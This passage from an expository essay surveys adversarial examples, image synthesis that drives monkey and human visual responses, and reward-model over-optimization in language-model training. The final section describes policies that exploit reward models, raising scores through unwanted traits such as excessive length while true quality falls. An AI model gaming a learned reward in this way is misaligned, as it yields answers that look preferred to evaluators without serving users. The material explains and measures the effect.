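where E denotes the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first condition and fails the second.

A feature can predict the label almost perfectly and still be fragile. Suppose every cat picture contains a faint pattern that raises half of its 10,000 pixels by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, and every dog picture contains the reverse. The rest of the picture varies randomly by about 0.2 per pixel, so nobody can see the pattern. Adding the pixels that the pattern raises in cats and subtracting the ones it lowers gives an average of 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a typical variation of 20. The sign of this total identifies nearly every animal. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02 against the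 pattern moves a cat from 100 to −100, the average for dogs.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas's team built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to people. They first trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs. For each photograph, they then picked a target category at random, made a small adversarial change that led the classifier to choose that category, and gave the altered photograph the target label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the small change connecting it to cats.

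They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the network trained on the altered pictures scored 87.9% and the one trained on the original data scored 96.6%.

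A stricter version assigned the targets by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, became a cat. Visible features now predicted the wrong label perfectly. A network that learned to call dog-shaped things cats would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. They must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds in real photographs, even though an easy visible cue was available.

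The reverse experiment removed non-robust features. The researchers used a robust network, one trained on adversarial examples so that small input changes affect its output less. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the robust network's last inner layer responded to it as it did to the photograph. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was accurate and also fairly robust, though its training included no adversarial examples. When the researchers built the pictures with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

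These results are relevant to the noise that feature visualization produces without a regularizer, because at least some patterns that look like noise predict labels. Ilyas and colleagues add that methods that force explanations to look sensible may hide features the network depends on.

### Are the features real?

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects replies published in the online journal *Distill*. The commentators largely reproduced the experiments but disputed what the results meant.

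In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the small changes might carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features, and estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. This weakens the result, but most of it still holds. Leakage is also a less natural explanation for the fixed-rule version, where any trace of a real cat has to compete with a clearly visible dog.

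Another commentator, Eric Wallace, objected that the first classifier had learned from correct labels and passed its knowledge on through the altered pictures. Ilyas's team accepted this description but answered that only the faint changes could carry that knowledge, so it could only concern non-robust features. Their answer seems right, but it means the experiment shows what one network can learn from another, and doesn't directly show what a network learns from photographs by itself.

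Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them with their target labels did not learn to classify ordinary photographs, so the examples contain nothing useful about the target category. Ilyas's group accepts that such examples exist and claims only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

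Two further papers question whether the useful patterns are as alien as they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed from several networks, and recognizable shapes, including a frog, emerged from the apparent noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

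### The superposition account

A rival explanation starts from how networks store features. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations rather than a single unit. Szegedy's group had already noticed that the pictures that most activate a random direction have as much in common as those that most activate one unit. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most pictures, so the layer can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

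Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, it adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the reading for feature j. Few features are active in ordinary pictures, so the interference is small, and the network learns a threshold that suppresses it. An attacker can activate many features at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.02, each contributes only 0.001, but together they raise the reading for "cat" by 1. Small changes to features add up just as the small changes to pixels did earlier, and this can happen at every layer.

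*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) raised this possibility but left open how much it explained in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the researchers made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, the packing decreased. Among the networks they compared, interference between features was about twice as strong in the non-robust ones as in the robust ones.

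Nobody can count the features in a full-sized image network, so they relied on indirect evidence. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to represent a layer's activity with a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that features overlap less in robust networks. In the last stage of a standard network, an ordinary photograph activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and a strong adversarial example activated 351.

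The account predicts that jump, but the jump could also have other causes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not alter superposition directly in the large networks, and so could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. In their small networks, vulnerability unexpectedly dropped for a while when features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

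The relabelling experiment is the hardest result for the superposition account to explain. If an adversarial "cat" consists of interference from unrelated features, it is unclear why a new network trained on such images should learn anything about real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering combinations come from circuits that are themselves useful. They do not test this, and the explanation would also require separately trained networks to have similar patterns of overlap. For now, Ilyas's account explains the relabelling result better, while superposition describes what happens inside the network in more detail. Both could be true of different examples, or of different parts of one change.

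### What robust networks change

In Goodfellow's experiments, training on adversarial examples cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and made its weights easier to interpret. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this second effect to make pictures. They optimized inputs to maximize one robust classifier's category scores, a procedure that yields noise in a standard network. Although the robust network had learned only to classify, they could use it to generate recognizable pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurred images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used a robust classifier to steer a separate image generator and got better pictures than with a standard classifier.

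These pictures are closer to the gull's red rod than noise is, because people can see which features the search has strengthened. They may also exaggerate those features, since the search can make a category's features stronger than they are in any photograph. But a picture can be recognizable without being exaggerated, so someone would have to measure the same features in synthesized and real pictures and show that they are stronger in the synthesized ones.

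The noise from a standard network may also pass the exaggeration test, which is whether the search strengthened something that training rewarded. If the faint patterns in the noise predict labels, it does pass, and the only reason it doesn't look like a caricature is that people can't see the patterns it exaggerates. Human recognition is therefore an unreliable guide to what training rewarded.

Robust networks also do not show which patterns a network would respond to without human constraints. To train one, researchers must decide which changes count as small, and the network then learns to ignore patterns that those changes can reverse. Ilyas's team describe this as imposing a human preference about features on the network. Feature visualization imposes a similar preference through the regularizer in its image search. Robust training builds the preference into the weights instead, so an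 image made from a robust network at least shows what that network responds to.

Progress towards robustness has been slow. In 2025, more than a decade after Szegedy's discovery, Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant defence. It requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Other methods can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a label, but only for the kind of change their designers specified. Researchers had also not agreed on the basic cause of adversarial examples.

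### Buckner on artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), thinks some non-robust features may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and mere noise. By artefacts he means systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

The Doppler effect is a familiar case. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. This pattern is neither noise nor a property of the horn, and it can mislead or inform depending on what the listener knows. A naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed, while someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

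His closer analogy is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the approximation overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives a false value for the signal there. It might help an engineer time a heartbeat, but could cause a serious mistake if the engineer needs the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

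A network also transforms its input in many steps, so its later layers could contain overshoots of their own. If they do, more training data and higher accuracy might not remove them, and a feature could predict labels well without belonging to the photographed object. Buckner wants researchers to classify non-robust features and find out which network designs produce each kind.

One example in Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) is a "containment", which mixes a robust feature with a useless one, such as 0.8 times a real cue plus 0.6 times a meaningless pattern. The mixture predicts the label because of the cue, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the pattern. The cue alone would do better, so the mixture looks like an artefact worth discarding. The relabelling experiment counts against containments as a full explanation, because an attack on the meaningless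 part would teach a new network nothing about real photographs, yet the new networks did learn about them.

Buckner also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers trust a finding more when several unlike methods agree. Transfer between networks is some evidence of this kind, but it is limited because most of the networks share a basic design and could share its artefacts, just as all ordinary camera lenses can produce flare. Buckner does not claim to know which features are artefacts. He also takes seriously the possibility that networks detect real patterns that humans cannot perceive, as birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see contrasts in plumage that people miss.

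### Wrong about the animal, right about the pattern

In the made-up example of cats and dogs, the attacker adds a dog pattern to the input. The network correctly detects the pattern but misidentifies the animal. Whether p, the part of the score that represents the input, has failed depends on whether we take it to represent patterns or animals.

Training rewarded correct labels on photographs, where the pattern and the animal always occurred together, so a rule that followed either one would have earned the same reward. The network therefore applies a rule that training rewarded but gives the wrong answer to the question its developers wanted answered. This resembles the sucralose drink more than the ice cream, because the cue is present without the thing it used to indicate. Fooling images with rows of repeated buttons are closer to the ice cream.

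The rival accounts lead to different conclusions about particular examples. If interference activates a network's "whisker" feature when the picture contains neither whiskers nor any pattern that goes with them, the network has misperceived the picture on any definition. Nakkiran's examples appear to be errors of this kind. When examples transfer between networks and can be used to train a new network to classify real photographs, the network is wrong only about which object the picture shows.

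Misclassifying an adversarial example does not amount to preferring it, because a classifier has no behaviour besides classifying that could reveal a preference. The same is true of strong responses to maximally activating images. People who use adversarial examples as an analogy for an AI's motives need a further argument to show that a system that misjudges an input also wants it.

However, classifiers have become far more accurate since AlexNet, and adversarial examples still defeat them. This goes against one expectation of the misperception reading, that better perception will reduce the errors. If Ilyas's team are right, ordinary training encourages the weakness, because a network that ignores a fragile but predictive pattern loses some accuracy on photographs. Developers who want a network to identify the animal without relying on such patterns have to build that requirement into the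 training.

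## Synthetic images that drive animal neurons, and adversarial images shown to people

Researchers have used input optimization to find images that make neurons in a monkey's brain fire faster than photographs do. They have also shown adversarial images to people to find out whether people make the same mistakes as image classifiers. Unlike classifiers, monkeys and people can look away, choose and refuse, so researchers can compare their extreme responses with their other behaviour.

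### Evolving images from a neuron's firing

Nobody knows the weights of all the connections that lead to a living neuron, so researchers cannot compute a gradient for it. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead used a procedure modelled on selective breeding. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system where some neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces and hands. A generative network trained on more than a million photographs served as a learned image prior, like those in feature visualization. It turned a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image.

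Each experiment began with 40 pictures of random grey texture. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses it uses to signal. The program kept the ten codes whose pictures had produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering high-scoring codes. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours. The researchers also showed the monkey ordinary reference pictures among the generated ones.

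Ponce's group ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, some on single neurons and some on small groups. The response to the synthetic pictures rose by 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal, and changed significantly in 45 of the experiments. The response to the reference pictures changed little, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. The highest response to any synthetic picture differed significantly from the highest response to any natural one in 25 experiments, and was higher in 24 of them.

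The synthetic pictures looked far from natural. In three separate runs, the pictures made for one neuron showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounder pink or brown area with several dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. Pictures for other sites showed two large black dots on a tan area, a small black square, or shapes with straight edges. At one site, photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown evoked about four more spikes per second than the synthetic pictures did, although the synthetic picture looked somewhat like that person.

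The synthetic images helped explain how neurons responded to ordinary ones, as optimized pictures do for artificial networks. Photographs that resembled a neuron's synthetic picture, as measured by the image network AlexNet, drew stronger responses than photographs that did not, and the synthetic picture itself drew the strongest. Ponce and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond along scales that extend beyond what the animal normally sees. Enquist and Arak's networks responded to tail length in the same way.

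It is less certain how far the responses exceeded the natural range. The reference sets, of 108 or 2,550 pictures, were small samples of what a monkey can see. A full run also tested about 7,500 synthetic pictures, and the highest of so many noisy readings is partly due to chance. The researchers retested one neuron two days later, showing each picture at least ten times, and pictures from later generations still drew larger responses than those from early generations.

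They also tried the method on an artificial network, where they could compare the results with more than 1.4 million photographs. Most of the evolved pictures activated their unit more strongly than any photograph did. In their example, a unit for the category "honeycomb", the evolved picture produced 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph. Borowski's group found the tenfold gap in another network using a search that could follow gradients, so the gains in monkeys may understate what a more powerful search would find. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the procedure more systematically on artificial units, because the same tests would have been impractical with living neurons.

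### Using a model to control neurons

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial neural network to predict how sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, respond to images. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they synthesized images that it predicted would produce a chosen pattern of activity. They then showed these images to macaques while recording from the V4 sites.

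In one version, Bashivan and colleagues tried to push a single site above its highest natural firing rate. In another, they tried to control a population of 5 to 40 sites independently, for instance by making one site highly active without exciting its neighbours. The images pushed the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They describe their control over whole populations as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

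The model's extreme images drove neurons in V4, which shows that such images can rely on something the model shares with a brain, much as adversarial examples can transfer between networks. An image that exploited only a quirk of the model's weights would have had little effect on the monkey's neurons. But the overlap is incomplete, since Ponce's group found that their evolved pictures could drive neurons even harder than pictures optimized with network models of those neurons.

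### A predicted response in the human face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied input optimization to a model of the human brain. They cite as precedents Bashivan's work and a 2019 study by Walker and colleagues that used predictive models to find what most excites neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. The model, TRIBE v2, is a network that predicts functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) signals at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. These signals track blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity.

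For each of seven visual regions, Bladon and Bent searched for a still image that would maximize

(mean response in the region) − (mean response elsewhere) − (a small penalty on the strength of the picture's waves)

They subtracted the response of other regions because a search based on one region alone tended to produce images that excited many. Each search took 3,000 steps and ran five times from different starting points. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, every run produced some facial features, such as eye-like patches, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. For a region that responds to motion, the runs produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph.

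The predicted face-area response was 0.339 for the optimized image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The optimized image's predicted response was about 4.2 times the photograph's, and Bladon and Bent call the image a super-stimulus. They did not test this prediction by showing the image to a person in a scanner, and they leave that to future work.

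The ratio also depends on where zero lies, because the scale runs in standard deviations from an average of zero. Measured from the response to noise, the optimized image scores 0.359 and the photograph 0.100, a ratio of 3.6. A third of a standard deviation is also not extreme for a brain signal, and a real recording would probably exceed it often while someone watched ordinary video. The comparison used one photograph, turned grey and repeated for 64 frames as a motionless clip, although the model was trained on moving video. Showing that the optimized image lies outside the natural range would require comparing it with many faces, preferably in the kind of video used for training.

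The highest-scoring image did not always show the clearest face. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, and the image gained a fine texture that they regard as adversarial.

### Altered photographs seen for a moment

People's brains are harder to record from, but people can report what they see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether photographs altered to fool several image networks would also mislead people. To make this more likely, they gave each network a first layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The alterations were noticeable on a screen but too weak to change what a person with unlimited time would call the object.

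Thirty-eight people saw each picture for roughly 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but rarely fools a network.

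In the most informative trials, both available answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration had no effect, people would choose its target half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups of pictures, and most often for spiders and snakes. Poor picture quality alone cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

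*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), a later review of the evidence, reports that the alterations lowered people's accuracy only slightly, by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same kind of picture with high confidence. The human error also fits the misperception reading, since people still see the original object when they have time to look properly.

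### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, set no time limit for participants. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. They used the fooling images made by Nguyen's group as well as altered digits, photographs and computer models of objects. They recruited 200 people for each experiment, except the one with three-dimensional objects, for which they recruited 400.

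Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
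| Same images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose among nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
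| Altered three-dimensional objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a participant who guesses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović's team calculated that about 45% of participants guessing blindly would count as agreeing under this rule. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures. Participants matched the machine at nearly five times the chance rate, so they saw something relevant in the pictures, but they disagreed with it about nine times out of ten.

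The agreement also came from a minority of pictures. One of the fooling images for "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was no better than chance. Dujmović's team suspected that people otherwise relied on superficial clues such as colour, so they took ten of the images and offered alternative labels that fit the same clues. For an orange curve that a network called a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5% with these labels and 49.8% with randomly chosen ones, where chance was 25%.

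In another experiment they compared different fooling images for the same categories. People agreed with the network well above chance on the images that a separate group had judged most typical, and below chance on the least typical, although the network's confidence was the same for both. The researchers also made new static-like images that two networks classified with high confidence. Agreement on these was at chance, and it was not significantly higher for any single image. Using pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks did not raise agreement either. With similar-looking alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

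On this evidence, people can recognize some of the features that cause a network's mistakes, but they generally cannot predict how a network will classify an image. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could interpret the faintest alterations at all, partly because of the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović's team replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, since the same algorithm produced both pictures that people could interpret and pictures that they could not, and networks also fail on changes of colour or pose that people can easily see.

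Zhou and Firestone distinguish what something looks like from what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can report either, whereas a classifier has to pick a label. A person who matches an orange blob to "bagel" has noticed a resemblance and has not mistaken the blob for food. No one has shown that the person would prefer the blob to a bagel.

### Images on which two networks disagree

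When a network and a person disagree about an adversarial image, the researcher has to assume that the person is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this during the search by looking for images on which two networks disagree. In simplified form, they maximized

c(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)}

where the terms in braces are the probability that network A gives to the digit 7 and the probability that network B gives to 3. Because the formula takes the lower of the two, the score is high only if both networks are confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.8, while 0.99 and 0.1 give 0.1. The version they used also required each network to reject the other's answer. At least one network must be wrong about any such image, and human judgments can then show which.

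Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they gave the probability that it was present, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. Unlike Zhou and Firestone's participants, they could say that a picture contained no digit. Another 60 people did the same for ten categories of small photographs, such as cats and horses, rating 420 synthetic images and 60 real ones.

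When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images generally looked meaningless to people. When the researchers paired an ordinary digit classifier with a generative model, people could almost always see the digit that the generative model detected. A generative model learns what pictures of each category look like, whereas a classifier learns only to tell the categories apart. For the small photographs, a network trained to do both predicted human judgments best, followed by two robust networks. No model predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did.

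This supports the explanation Nguyen's group gave for exaggeration. But the generative models' advantage did not extend to real digits, for which ordinary classifiers predicted people's judgments better. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) argue in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that failures like these should guide improvements to brain models and do not by themselves refute the approach.

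### Why strong firing is not a preference

Brains also contain neurons that respond more strongly to some synthetic images than to any natural image researchers have tried. These experiments don't show that the animals want such images. Ponce's monkeys had to look at a fixed point whatever appeared there, and a program chose the next images based on the neuron's firing, so the monkeys could choose only when to stop cooperating.

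A neuron can respond far beyond its natural range without affecting what the animal wants. Suppose a monkey's liking for a picture depends on the average activity of 1,000 neurons that all fire at 50 spikes per second. A synthetic picture that doubles the firing of one neuron and leaves the rest alone raises the average to 50.05, an increase of 0.1%. Or suppose that liking depends on one neuron only, but levels off:

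v(r) = min(r, 100)

where r is the neuron's firing rate. If the best photograph produces 100 spikes per second and the synthetic picture 150, the monkey likes them equally. In both cases the extreme response arises in p, the part that represents the picture, and v, the part that evaluates it, hardly registers it or does not register it at all.

The first example has a limit, because a search can target many neurons at once. Ponce's group also evolved pictures to raise the average response of an array of up to 32 recording sites. In three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites responded more strongly by the end of the search. Even so, an array in the visual cortex covers only a small part of the brain, and its activity mainly reflects what the animal sees.

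It is also hard to infer what an animal likes from a neuron's strongest responses. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little or no meaning in common. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It may be detecting a shape that all three pictures contain, which wouldn't show that the monkey likes any of them.

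### When an extreme response reaches behaviour

Some animals act on supernormal stimuli, as Tinbergen's gull chicks and oystercatcher did. Somewhere between the bird's eyes and its muscles, the artificial object must produce a stronger response than the natural one, and later processing must not cancel the difference. This is easier to understand if only a few features trigger the behaviour, as Tinbergen thought. Many processing steps separate the monkey's visual neurons from its actions, so a synthetic image is less likely to affect its behaviour this directly, but the experiments do not rule it out.

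The inferotemporal cortex feeds into the amygdala, a region involved in processing emotions. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Bashivan's team planned to extend their model to the inferotemporal cortex, and hoped that images might one day help treat depression by driving the right neurons. An image that reliably changed someone's mood would be much closer to a superstimulus for the whole person than one that excites a site in V4. Strong activity in the amygdala would not be enough to identify such an image, though, because a frightening picture might cause it too.

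An animal's gaze is another possible link. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* used the same kind of generator as Ponce's group and related the resulting images to where monkeys looked. But even if monkeys look at the parts of a scene that resemble a neuron's synthetic image, that is weak evidence that they want what they see, since they may look because those parts are informative.

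A more direct test would let the monkey press a lever to see either a picture evolved for one group of its neurons or the photograph that excites those neurons most. Pictures evolved for other neurons would be a useful control, since they share the generator's style and are equally novel. If the monkey worked harder for the picture that matched the recorded neurons, and harder still for pictures from later generations that drove them further beyond their natural range, the neural response would have predicted behaviour. Researchers could then temporarily silence those neurons and see whether the preference disappeared, which would show whether the neurons cause the behaviour or only respond alongside it.

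Even that would leave open whether the monkey had mistaken the picture for something else, such as another monkey. Its other behaviour could help settle this, as the chicks' silence in front of rods did for Conover and Miller. A monkey that made social gestures at the picture would probably be taking it for a companion. If the monkey made none, and kept working for the picture long after learning that it brought neither food nor company, the superstimulus reading would be more plausible.

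## Text that exploits reward models

A reward model's score is closer to a preference than a neuron's firing rate or a classifier's confidence is, because developers train the model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then use the score to train a chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. This second training is a search for high-scoring text, and it can find text that scores well without being good.

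### How pairwise choices become a score

Developers begin with a language model that can already answer questions. For each prompt they collect two answers and ask someone to pick the better one. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, R(x, y). Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average of

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the answer the person chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the penalty rises to 2.13.

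The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and ratios between scores are meaningless.

Researchers call the language model that they train with these scores the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard form, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also describe, the program maximizes

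(average score) − λ · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the original model assign to answer y. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy produces answers that the original model would rarely produce.

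A reward model literally has a learned preference, but the policy trained on its scores need not share it. The same is true of Enquist and Arak's birds, where the female's preference determines which tails spread and males grow long tails without having to prefer them.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Over-optimization means raising a learned score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these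 labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the selected answers differ from its usual ones by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

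R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the formula gives:

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.0 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
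| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. At d = 4 the gain is zero, so picking the highest-scoring of 24 million answers would be no better on average than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for a given gain in quality, so the same d does not represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

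Random error in the scores does not explain why quality falls. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then 1 point better than the mean on average, and those that score 4 points above it are 2 points better. Noise accounts for half the apparent gain, but average quality still rises with the score.

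Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, with no examples of answers that are too long. The same thing happened with the 20 cm tail. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

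Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

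The design leaves out errors in human choices, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. People may pick an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will then reward wrong answers.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some developers now train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, which leaves the learned score implicit in the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still over-optimize, and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones.

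Gao's group had found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as picking the largest of many random numbers with the help of M comparisons between them. Apart from constants, the gain can then be no larger than about

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This agrees with the initial rise in Gao's formula, which is proportional to √K, and it adds a stopping point. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization risks making the answers worse.

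Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, peak quality followed √log M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, while a straight line in M reached only 0.571. But log M without the square root reached 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human judges or by training a policy.

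### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Researchers can search every possible very short answer to a question, although they can't search every possible picture. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family, and nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models.

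A small Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", followed by "felicity". "Wonder" and "hope" also ranked near the top, as did "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, ahead of "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination".

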